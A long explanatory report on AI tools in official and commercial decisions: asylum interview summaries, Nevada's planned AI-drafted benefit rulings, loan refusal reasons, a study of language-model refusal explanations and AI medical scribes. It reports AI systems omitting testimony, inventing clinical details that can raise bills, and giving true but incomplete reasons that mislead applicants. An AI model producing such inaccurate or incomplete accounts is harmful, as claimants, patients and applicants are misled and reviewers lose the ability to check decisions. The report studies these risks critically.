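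Tuckett's inspection also casts doubt on whether everyone follows the rule to read everything. In his survey, 84% of caseworkers said senior managers prioritised quantity, and only about a quarter said they regularly met their targets. Caseworkers under that pressure have a strong incentive to rely on the summary alone. Inspectors also found evidence that some staff had misused ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in decision letters and interviews, although the department does not permit Copilot for this work. Managers said they had dealt with these cases.

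The national figures do not yet show the time savings. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing and the mix of cases could explain much of this, so it does not show that the tools slowed decisions.

### How an omission disappears

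Suppose a woman mentions late in her asylum interview that police questioned her sister about her a month after she fled. The AI summary covers her arrest and her journey but leaves out the police visit. The caseworker skims the transcript with the summary alongside, misses the passage and concludes that the authorities have lost interest in her. In the refusal letter, the caseworker accepts that she was arrested, cites the country policy note and explains why one old arrest does not put her at risk. These are the caseworker's real reasons, but nothing in them indicates that the police visit was overlooked.

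Fabrications are easier to catch than omissions. Pasquale (2025) recounts in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* that staff of two American federal judges used AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed fake quotations to defendants. A lawyer can look up the law and search the file for the quotation, but an omission leaves no false statement in the letter to check.

The woman's lawyer has the transcript and may notice that the letter never mentions her sister. But the caseworker may have thought the visit unimportant, read about it and forgotten, or never seen the passage. Comparing the summary with the transcript would help to show which happened. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth reports that they cannot see the summary, and Turley confirmed that the department does not specifically tell them it has used AI.

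Similarly, the Home Office's quality assessors ask whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support of the claim, but they do not check the summary. An assessor who reads the whole transcript may find the police visit and mark the decision down. They will probably record the error as the caseworker's, because nothing in the letter connects it with the tool. This makes it less reassuring that assessors in the pilot attributed none of the faulty decisions to the summaries.

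An appeal may overturn the woman's refusal without revealing what caused it. An asylum tribunal can hear her evidence afresh and believe her account of the police visit, regardless of what the caseworker read. The asylum unit might never learn the result. Tuckett found that the Home Office had been unable to give its units data on appeal outcomes since it changed computer systems, though it expected to fix this by the end of 2025. And if an omission leads an official to grant asylum by mistake, the claimant has no reason to appeal.

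A caseworker who interviewed the applicant may remember the sister even if the summary leaves her out. Nearly three-quarters of the caseworkers in Tuckett's survey said that in their unit the interviewer always or often decides the claim too. But memory fades with delay, and it can't help if the interviewer leaves before the decision. In the year to May 2025, 42% of caseworkers left.

### Nevada's five-minute rulings

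Nevada planned to have the model write the reasons as well. A person who disputes a decision about unemployment benefit has a hearing before an official called an appeals referee, who then issues a ruling. Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, describes the state employment department's plan to use a Google cloud service that would process the hearing transcript and evidence, recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and supply an analysis. A referee who agreed would sign the ruling and issue it. If the referee disagreed, they would revise the document and the department would investigate the discrepancy.

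The department expected the system to cut the work on each ruling from three hours to five minutes. In November 2025, Pasquale still called the system a plan and gave no results on its speed, its accuracy or how often referees disagreed with it.

Most people can read about 1,200 words in five minutes, which is enough for a short ruling but not for a hearing transcript. A referee who conducted the hearing could check the draft against their own memory and notes, but any other referee would largely be relying on the draft. Agreeing with the draft is also much less work than disagreeing, since agreeing takes only a signature.

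The investigations could at least record how often referees disagree with the drafts. If they almost never disagreed, either the drafts would be very good or the referees would be approving them without proper checks. The department could find out which by slipping in some drafts with deliberate errors.

A mistake that the referee misses may be hard to undo. Pasquale recounts press reports in which experts warned that a Nevada district court "cannot substitute its own judgment for the judgment of the appeal referee". Suppose a worker says she was sacked and her employer says she resigned. The referee has to decide whom to believe, and a court has good reason to respect that decision because the referee heard them both. But if the model drafted a finding that the employer was more credible, and the referee signed it after a quick look, the court would be deferring to an assessment that no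 person had made. A British asylum tribunal, by contrast, can form its own view of the facts.

Pasquale suggests requiring referees to check every factual statement and credibility finding in a draft. This would catch false statements and make referees think about whom they believed, but it would not reveal testimony that the model had left out. To find that, referees would need to go back to the transcript, which would use up much of the time the department hoped to save.

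### A duty to consider the material personally

Australian courts have dealt with summaries written by people. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), Aboriginal women had objected to a development on land they considered sacred, near Hindmarsh Island in South Australia, but would not explain their reasons in public. Heritage law required the minister to consider people's representations, and he relied on a summary of important ones. The Federal Court held that this did not meet the requirement.

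Justice Burchett accepted that a minister can have help finding out what the documents contain, but held that he must know the facts and arguments in them before evaluating them. In the same case, Justice Kiefel held that a mere summary is not enough, because the minister would be considering "someone else's view" of the representations. A complete and accurate AI summary might be permissible help under Burchett's approach, but it would not replace the originals under Kiefel's.

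The case is an imperfect guide for the Home Office because it concerned a duty that a particular statute gave to a minister, and British courts do not have to follow it. But the department already tells caseworkers to read all the evidence, which is close to Kiefel's standard. A claimant's main difficulty would be proving that a caseworker had not read it all.

In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), an Australian minister had personally cancelled two men's visas. The papers came to more than 700 pages, but evidence about the timing showed that he had spent at most 43 minutes on the two cases together. The Federal Court inferred that he could not have given them the consideration the law required. The signed decisions would not have shown this. Pasquale thinks it would be excessive to make a minister read every page of such a file, but argues that the minister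 must personally consider the core arguments and any point that could decide the case.

By that reasoning, a Nevada ruling signed after five minutes would look vulnerable if the referee had not conducted the hearing. But American courts focus on whether an agency has explained its decision adequately, as *State Farm* requires, and a model can write an explanation that appears to meet that test. Pasquale takes the requirement to "articulate" an explanation to imply that someone has thought about it. That is a reasonable argument for a future case, but a judge who saw only a coherent ruling would have no obvious reason to ask who had done the thinking.

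### Proving a breach from the file

British and Australian courts can also strike down a decision if an official has fettered their discretion by following a rule or another person's view so rigidly that they stopped considering the individual case. Pasquale, drawing on a book by the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng, notes that this could apply to officials who rely too heavily on a machine, but that American law has no such doctrine. The doctrine would suit Nevada's system better than the Home Office's, because Nevada's model recommends an outcome, which a referee might follow automatically. The Home Office's tool only summarises an interview, and refugee status depends on whether the claimant meets a legal definition, which leaves less room for discretion.

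A single file would rarely prove that a referee fettered their discretion, because the signed document is the same whether the referee agreed after careful thought or automatically. A lawyer would need evidence of a pattern, such as agreement with nearly every draft, or of an instruction to follow the recommendations.

*Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), commissioned by Open Rights Group, concluded that the UK Home Office's use of the tools was likely to be unlawful. According to Electronic Immigration Network, part of the argument is that caseworkers who rely on summaries may overlook relevant considerations or make material errors of fact.

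A lawyer could prove some of these errors from the papers. If the refusal letter states that the woman never claimed the police were still looking for her, her lawyer can point to the passage about her sister, whether or not the mistake came from the summary. If the letter does not mention the visit, the lawyer can argue that any careful official would have dealt with it, but the Home Office can answer that the caseworker read the passage and gave it little weight. The file alone may not show who is right. The summary and a log of when the caseworker opened the transcript would help. Open Rights Group notes that caseworkers do not have to verify the output against the original, so a lack of evidence that they checked it would not prove that they broke a rule.

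Under Australian legislation, what written reasons leave out is somewhat more informative. Where a federal law requires written reasons, the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 requires the decision-maker to set out the findings on material questions of fact and refer to the evidence behind them. In *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Yusuf* (2001), which concerned a similar duty on a refugee tribunal, the High Court of Australia held that if the tribunal's reasons do not mention a matter, a judge may infer that the tribunal did not regard it as material. If the matter was plainly important, that inference can reveal a legal error. An Australian claimant in the woman's position could therefore use the omission of the police visit as evidence of such an error, even without knowing why it was left out.

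The inference depends on the decision-maker having written the reasons, or at least having checked that they were complete. If a model drafts them, a missing fact may show only that the model left it out, although the official who signed would have trouble using that as a defence. A more serious problem is that a model with access to the whole file can mention every document and attach a plausible finding to each. The reasons would then appear to satisfy the Act, and a judge would have no omission from which to infer that the official had missed something.

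## Letters that explain a refused loan or benefit

A lender that uses a scoring model, a formula that estimates risk from the details of an application, can come close to finding out which details led to a refusal. It can change one detail, run the formula again and see whether the result changes. Many benefit rules can be tested similarly, because an official can apply the same written conditions to a slightly different household. An auditor can therefore check the refusal letter against the decision process as well as the file. By contrast, nobody can replay an asylum caseworker's reading of a file to find out which passage mattered.

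### What an American lender must state

In the United States, a lender takes "adverse action" when it refuses credit, closes an account, worsens the terms or declines to raise a limit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle the applicant to the "principal reasons" for that action. The lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either give the reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them.

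The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, officially interprets these duties in its *Comment for 1002.9*, which says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may cite only factors in that system and must include every factor that was a principal reason. If a person made the decision, the reasons must concern what that person reviewed. When an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

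These rules prohibit some plausible letters. Suppose a scoring system refuses a loan application, and the lender has a language model write the letter from the applicant's file. The file shows that the applicant has changed jobs three times, so the model cites unstable employment. That is true of the applicant and sounds sensible, but the letter breaks the rules if the scoring system never used employment history. An auditor can find the error by comparing the letter with the scoring system's list of inputs.

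The notice can still explain very little. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The regulation does not require a specific number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

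Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, connect the demand that lenders give their real reasons with two purposes of the law. A 1976 Senate report argued that lenders would be discouraged from discriminating if they knew they had to explain their decisions. That deterrent fails if a lender can refuse someone because of their race and blame their income. The notice is also meant to show applicants why they fell short, so that they can improve their finances or correct a mistake. If a credit file wrongly lists another person's unpaid debt, the applicant needs a letter that mentions unpaid debts to know what to correct.

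### Federal guidance in late 2026

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In 2022 it stated that lenders owe applicants accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that a lender cannot tick the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample form if that reason does not specifically and accurately describe the real one. The form has 23 ready-made reasons and a blank space, according to the National Law Review.

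Neither circular is still in force. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The CFPB said it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, but that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a summary by the National Consumer Law Center, notes that the CFPB did not question the content of any of the documents in its notice.

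The statute and the official interpretation of Regulation B are still binding after the withdrawal, as Shanklin and colleagues report, and a rule the CFPB published in April 2026 kept the notice requirements. That rule removed the "effects test", which concerned neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group. Lenders still may not treat an applicant worse because of a characteristic such as race, and this is the kind of discrimination that honest reasons are most likely to expose.

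A lender with an opaque model must still give the actual reasons, although no CFPB circular now states this requirement. The greater change may be in enforcement. In the same 2025 notice, the CFPB said it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require and noted that other federal regulators and the states have overlapping powers.

*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) explains that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must also disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or new account, and let them correct inaccuracies. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's rules also cover firms that service loans or collect debts. Seeing all the data would help an applicant whose file wrongly includes another person's debt, even if the refusal letter did not mention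 that debt.

### The European right to an explanation

European law requires a fuller account of the process. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, and the Court of Justice of the European Union decided the resulting case on 27 February 2025. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025). CK's credit score was good, so the refusal made no sense to her (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025).

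The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, and the court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to do in practice. The CJEU answered that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A CJEU press release summarises this answer, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the main passage.

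The court also held that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far the result would have changed with different data. CK could then learn, for example, whether a different address or a longer payment history would have got her the contract. An American notice that said only "length of residence" would not tell her this. But the American lender has to offer its reasons without being asked, while CK had to request an explanation and then go to court for it.

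Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect someone and are based on certain high-risk systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for judging individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk, and the Act also lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

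It is unclear when people can start to use Article 86. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that recent amendments postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But a lender could argue that the provision classifying its system as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so nobody can rely on Article 86 until December 2027. The GDPR right that CK used does not depend on either date.

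### How a bank can pick the reasons

Traditional scorecards made it easy for lenders to identify the real reasons for a refusal because each factor earned its own points. The official interpretation of Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average, either among applicants who barely passed or among all applicants, and naming the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. The CFPB also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results.

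In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on another. High card borrowing, for example, might matter much more for someone with a short credit history than for someone with a long one. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo, proposes a way to divide such joint effects among the factors. The bank later applied for a patent on it. The method starts with a model that estimates the probability of default and refuses applications above a cutoff. It converts the probability to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment, because lenders usually build these models on that scale.

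The bank then chooses a reference applicant whom the model would approve, and divides the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors. Suppose the refused applicant has a risk score of 5 and the reference applicant has a 1, and they differ in card borrowing and length of credit history. Replacing the refused applicant's borrowing with the reference applicant's lowers the score to 2. Replacing the length of credit history instead lowers it to 3.

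If the bank changes borrowing first, the score falls by 3, and changing the history then lowers it by 1 more. If it changes the history first, the score falls by 2, and changing the borrowing lowers it by another 2. Averaging over both orders gives borrowing a contribution of 2.5 and history a contribution of 1.5, which add up to the full difference of 4. In symbols, the contribution of borrowing is

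½ × {[f(D, D) − f(A, D)] + [f(D, A) − f(A, A)]}

where f is the risk score, D is the declined applicant's value and A is the approved applicant's value. Borrowing comes first in each pair and history second.

With three factors there are six orders and eight combinations to score. The general method is called Baseline Shapley, after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to share the gains of a cooperative game among its players. The bank names the factors with the largest contributions. It doesn't need access to the model's inner workings, because it only has to run the model on different combinations of values. But the method explains only the score, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge that a person guided by the score may make the final decision.

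The contributions always add up exactly, but they depend on the reference applicant. Suppose a simple model adds 0.2 to the risk score for every ten percentage points of card limit used, and subtracts 0.1 for every year of credit history. A refused applicant uses 60% of her limit and has four years of history. If the lender compares her with an approved applicant who uses 10% and has 20 years of history, her borrowing contributes 1.0 and her history 1.6. If the lender compares her with one who uses 30% and has five years of history, her borrowing contributes 0.6 and her history only 0.1. Both letters would describe the model correctly, but the first would lead with her short history, which she can only wait to lengthen, and the second with her borrowing, which she could pay down.

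According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly compare an applicant with a reference applicant who has the best or nearly the best value on every factor. They suggest that a median would be more reasonable, and also discuss using the nearest point at which the model would have approved the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval cutoff, because the letter is supposed to explain why the applicant did not qualify. That reference is better for someone who wants to reapply. A lender could still defend a more distant one, because the official interpretation permits a comparison with the average of all applicants.

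Banks often combine related data into one factor so that they can describe it in a letter, but this can also hide useful detail. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large contribution from "revolving credit" does not show whether the applicant has used much of their limit, has a high balance or has a low limit. An applicant might need to repay debt in one case and ask for a higher limit in another.

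Averaging over orders can even leave the most useful reason out of the letter. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short history and high card use together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a letter with two reasons names missed payments and enquiries. Yet an applicant who corrected only their card use would cut the score by 4, whereas correcting the missed payments would cut it by 3 and correcting the enquiries by 2.5. The letter would give them no reason to check whether the credit file overstated their card use.

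Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem, but it could miss factors that act jointly. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors would appear to have no effect. Regulation B does not settle how a bank should treat joint effects, so an auditor needs to know which method the bank used and why.

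### Tests of faithfulness that disagree

Computer scientists have published many tests of whether an explanation is faithful, but Shanklin and colleagues show that accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. An auditor therefore may not be able to settle the matter with a standard test.

Sufficiency measures how much the score drops when every factor except the named ones is reset to a baseline. A small drop is good, because it means the named factors nearly account for the score by themselves. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when only the named factors are reset. A large drop is good here, because it means the score depended on them.

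Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example with four abstract factors and a score of 20 in favour of the original decision. If the decision is a refusal and the factors are a short history, missed payments, card use and recent enquiries, two competing letters give these results:

| Factors named in the letter | Score with only these factors left | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these factors | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
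|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed payments and card use | 7 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| Card use and recent enquiries | 6 | 14 | 1 | 19 |

The letter about missed payments and card use does best on sufficiency, and the letter about card use and enquiries does best on comprehensiveness. A third test, infidelity, checks whether the weight given to each factor matches the change in score when only that factor changes. The explanation that does best on this test ranks short history and missed payments highest, but it comes last on both of the other tests.

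Shanklin and colleagues argue that calling an explanation faithful doesn't specify what it claims. A letter that lists two factors could mean that they were almost enough for a refusal, or that the case for refusal would fail without them. The letter's purpose should determine which one it means.

The choice of test matters to the applicant. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a score above 3. An applicant who corrects their missed payments and card use still scores 5 and is refused again, while one who corrects their card use and enquiries scores 1 and gets the loan. The letter that names missed payments and card use is better by sufficiency but gives worse advice. A lender that can choose the test after seeing the results can pick the one that makes its letters look best, so an auditor should ask it to fix the test in advance and explain the choice.

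### A true reason and a second refusal

Written eligibility rules can produce the same problem without any scoring. Under the American public-housing rules, a family cannot be admitted if it has net assets above $100,000 or owns a home suitable for it to live in. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that is ineligible on both grounds. Gemma-4-12B, a small language model that anyone can download, received the rules and the application. It correctly explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. But a family that brought its assets below $100,000 and applied again would be refused a second time because it still owned the home.

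The explanation lacks what Arunkumar calls recourse validity. An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. For example, advising a student to apply for a different kind of grant from the one they want does not give them recourse.

Whether one true reason gives an applicant recourse depends on how the reasons for refusal overlap. A reason here means a set of facts, all of them needed, that forces a refusal whatever the other facts are. The family has two, its assets and its home. The explanation must cite at least one fact from every reason. Otherwise, the facts in the missed reason stay the same and still force a refusal. Citing a fact from each is sufficient because the unchanged facts then contain no complete reason, so some change to the cited facts leads to approval. One fact can be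 enough when all the reasons share it. The family's reasons share no facts, so the explanation has to mention both the assets and the home.

Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs that could calculate every reason for every refusal. Three covered food assistance, federal student aid and public housing, and four controlled access to computer systems. In six of the seven, for at least 95% of the refusals that had several reasons, no single true reason was enough to show the person how to get the decision reversed. The exception was a set of permissions for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which the reasons had a fact in common.

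The study then tested 20 language models on sample refusals and scored 141,750 explanations. The models were usually told to write two to four sentences for an audit log, and were normally given the rules, the request and the decision. Another language model extracted the facts that each explanation cited. In a sample of 200 that Arunkumar checked by hand, the extracted facts led to the same verdict on recourse 95% of the time.

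When a refusal had several reasons, checking whether the explanation cited a true one did not separate successful explanations from failed ones. Arunkumar measured this with AUROC, the probability that a check scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half, so random guessing gets 0.5. The AUROC across all 20 language models was 0.49, as the overlap condition predicts, because most failed explanations also cited a true reason. When a refusal had only one reason, the same check worked well, with an AUROC of 0.93 for the smaller language models.

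Asking a language model to judge whether the reasons were correct hardly helped. Three judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62. When Arunkumar instead asked the judges whether changing the named facts would get the request approved, the AUROC was 0.97 for the strongest judge but only 0.67 for the weakest. An auditor who samples refusal letters can therefore get a much better answer by asking the second question, if the judge is good enough.

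More capable language models gave recourse far more often. For refusals with several reasons, the five frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in 92% to 99% of cases, the middle-sized open models in 44% to 97%, and the smallest in 23% to 70%. Four of the open models gave recourse in 40% to 77% of cases when they answered directly, and in 89% to 99% when they could reason first. Refusals with four or more separate reasons remained difficult, and the frontier models averaged 84% on them. Arunkumar mostly ran these models at a low reasoning setting, though, and one of them reached 93% at a high setting.

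The test behind these figures is lenient, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even one it never suggests. Arunkumar also asked three of the smaller language models to state exactly what the person should change. They proposed a usable change in more than 80% of their explanations, but making that change got the request approved only 17% to 21% of the time. The study does not show how often real families receive such bad advice, because it involved no applicants, simplified the rules and gave every possible combination of facts equal weight.

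### Running the rule before sending the letter

The simplest improvement was to ask the model for every rule that caused the refusal. Fourteen open models had been giving recourse less than 90% of the time, and this change raised the rate for all of them, by 14 to 61 percentage points. It also made the explanations longer, and most of the smallest language models cited more irrelevant facts.

Giving the language model the reasons worked better. A program that applies the rules can list every independent reason, so the language model only has to put the list into readable English. Three of the smaller language models averaged 95% with this help. When Arunkumar gave the strongest open model only the request and the decision, without the rules, its rate on public-housing refusals fell from 100% to 15%.

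An agency can also test the advice before sending the letter by changing the facts as the letter suggests and applying the rules again to see whether the family would qualify. For public housing, this would reveal the second refusal before the family had spent any money. A lender can do the same with its scoring model, although Regulation B does not require it to check that an applicant who fixed the named factors would get the loan.

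Sometimes nothing an applicant can do will reverse a refusal. In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of the refusals with several reasons depended partly on facts that an applicant could not reasonably change, such as citizenship. If a letter lists every true reason but doesn't say that one of them can't reasonably be changed, the applicant could still fix the others for nothing. Arunkumar did not measure whether the language models warned people about this.

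The family's letter was faithful to the rules and would probably satisfy a reviewer who only compared it with the file, but it would fail the family. A reviewer could find the failure by consulting the rules themselves, but not by rereading the letter. This safeguard is possible because the decision follows from rules that a computer can apply, and it is only as reliable as the facts entered. Somebody still has to judge whether a house is suitable for the family. When a language model makes the decision, there is no separate rule to consult, so researchers have to experiment on the model to find out whether its stated reasons are the real ones.

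## Clinical notes written by AI and the bills that rest on them

American health insurers usually pay for a doctor's visit according to a code on the bill. An insurer that doubts the code can ask for the clinical note, the doctor's record of what the patient reported, what the doctor concluded and what they decided to do. Nobody can rerun the visit to check the note, the way a lender can rerun its scoring model to test a refusal letter. Many doctors now let an AI scribe, a program that listens to the conversation, write the first draft of the note.

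### One note, several uses

A doctor who sees a patient again after six months, or a colleague who has never met them, relies on the clinical note to know why the patient takes a drug or why someone ruled out a disease. Lawyers in a malpractice case use the note as evidence of what the doctor knew and did. The note also supports the bill. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, explains that medical coders read the note with the patient's other documents and assign standard codes for the diagnoses and services, which go on the insurance claim.

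For an insurer, the clinical note works much like a statement of reasons. The Texas Medical Association's *Cigna Downcoding Policy Threatens Payment; TMA Urges Repeal* says the medical record documents physicians' clinical reasoning, and argues that an insurer should read the whole record before paying less than the doctor billed.

A colleague reading the note in a hurry wants only the few facts that matter, but a billing coder needs a record of every problem the doctor dealt with, and the payment rules favour the fuller note.

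### How one sentence can raise the price of a visit

American doctors bill office visits with codes published by the American Medical Association (AMA). For patients the practice already knows, the codes run from 99211 to 99215, and the higher ones pay more. New patients have a separate series that ends at 99205. Since 2021, doctors have set the level by either their total time on the visit that day or the complexity of the medical decision-making. The older rules gave more weight to how much of the patient's history and physical examination the doctor recorded.

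Decision-making has three elements: the problems the doctor addressed, the data they ordered or reviewed, and the risk of the treatment. The visit reaches a given level if at least two of the three do.

Suppose a man sees his family doctor about high blood pressure, which is under control. The doctor renews his prescription and orders no tests. Near the end of the visit, the doctor asks about his asthma, hears that it is also under control, and tells him to keep using the same inhaler. The billing level for the visit depends on whether the note includes the asthma.

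| Element | Note without the asthma | Note with the asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Problems addressed | One stable chronic illness: low | Two stable chronic illnesses: moderate |
| Data ordered or reviewed | None: minimal | None: minimal |
| Risk of treatment | Prescription drug: moderate | Prescription drug: moderate |
| Billing code | 99213 | 99214 |

The higher code depends on a sentence such as "asthma stable, continue inhaler". If the doctor dealt with the asthma but forgot to write it down, the coder has to choose the lower code and the practice loses money it earned. An AI scribe that recorded the exchange would include the sentence, and the higher bill would be correct.

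But a condition counts only if the doctor assesses or treats it. Suppose the man had only mentioned his asthma and the doctor had moved on. If the scribe's draft contained the same sentence, the note would support a higher bill for a decision the doctor never made. A doctor skimming the draft could easily leave the sentence in, since the man does have asthma and use an inhaler. An auditor who had only the note could not tell the two visits apart.

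The doctor could also bill 99214 by spending at least 30 minutes on the patient that day. A recording would help check the time, although the rule also counts time spent on the patient outside the consulting room.

### Trials of AI scribes

GAO cites an AMA survey that found the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. Hospitals bought AI scribes largely to reduce doctors' paperwork, and two randomised trials support that use, although the time savings were modest.

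*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial published in *NEJM AI* and funded partly by the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual methods for two months. According to software logs, physicians given a scribe called Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5% compared with the control group, while those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Physicians used the scribes in about three visits out of ten, so the averages probably understate the time saved when they used one. In surveys, users of both products said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

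In a smaller trial, also in *NEJM AI*, all practitioners eventually got the scribe, but researchers randomised when, so those still waiting served as a comparison (a stepped-wedge design). Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the trial followed 66 practitioners in two states for 24 weeks. With the scribe, they spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes, and their scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. They also appeared to work half an hour less a day outside normal hours, but that difference disappeared when the researchers removed the most extreme days.

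Professional coders in that trial also reviewed the diagnosis codes and found them more accurate with the scribe. This is some of the best evidence that AI notes can improve billing records. However, a diagnosis code only identifies the illness, so a correct code doesn't show that the higher payment is justified. In the asthma example, the diagnosis would be correct for both visits, but only one would justify the higher payment.

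Evidence on the quality of the notes is less favourable. According to RT Magazine, researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, the US government's health service for former soldiers, gave recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians for a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits, and the AI notes were weaker on accuracy, thoroughness and usefulness, among other qualities. But the clinicians were working from a recording, without other patients waiting, and the raters saw AI drafts that no doctor had corrected. The study therefore tests the drafts doctors receive from a scribe more than the notes that end up in patients' files.

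### Errors in the drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians who had volunteered to use an AI scribe assessed 356 of its drafts, usually within hours of the visit. They found that 18% of the drafts left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained information that the AI had made up, and 9.3% included things from the conversation that were wrong or attributed to the wrong person. Two-thirds had no errors, but 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error that a physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

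One draft incorrectly listed diabetes. Another omitted a CT scan that the doctor had discussed, and a third recorded a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. The physicians rated these errors by their danger to patients, but some could also affect payment. A visit could be billed at a higher level if the draft invented a chronic illness, or at a lower level if it omitted one. The pilot did not measure whether the errors tended to raise or lower bills.

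The physicians had been in the room, so they had a better chance of spotting an omission than an asylum caseworker reading a summary of an interview someone else conducted. But they could check the draft only against their memory, and might have forgotten the same detail the scribe left out, so the true rate of omissions could be higher than 18%.

The scribe's vendor also measured how much physicians changed the drafts. Of the 960 notes it had figures for, physicians signed 143, about 15%, without changing a word. This doesn't prove that they signed without checking, since two-thirds of the assessed drafts needed no correction. The differences between physicians are more worrying. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%, though personal style would explain some of that gap. Planting errors in drafts would help a hospital find out whether physicians check them, provided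 it removed the errors before they reached a patient's file. Planted errors could also test Nevada's referees.

GAO reports that few independent studies have evaluated the accuracy of AI scribes, and that some products may not keep the recording or transcript. Without either, a hospital has no record of the visit to check the note against, though it can ask the doctor what happened.

### Bills at hospitals that adopted the scribes

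Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* examined bills from six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest new-patient codes rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points, and at one system it went from 60.5% to 80.0%. The share of established-patient visits billed at the two highest codes for those patients rose by between seven and 12 points.

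Trilliant did not compare these systems with similar ones that had no scribes. Its study period also starts well before most hospitals used scribes, and includes both the pandemic and the 2021 change in the billing rules. In an earlier Trilliant analysis of American physician offices, code 99214 alone grew from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits between 2018 and 2023. Although the measure is different, this growth suggests that much of the increase at the six systems would have happened without AI.

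Trilliant, which HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) describes as an adviser to providers, insurers and drugmakers, considers fraud unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among doctors or vendors across unrelated organisations. It thinks the scribes probably recorded work that doctors had failed to bill for. Trilliant may be right, but bills could be inflated without a conspiracy. If each hospital buys a scribe that produces fuller notes, and each doctor accepts a few sentences like the one about asthma, the average code will rise everywhere.

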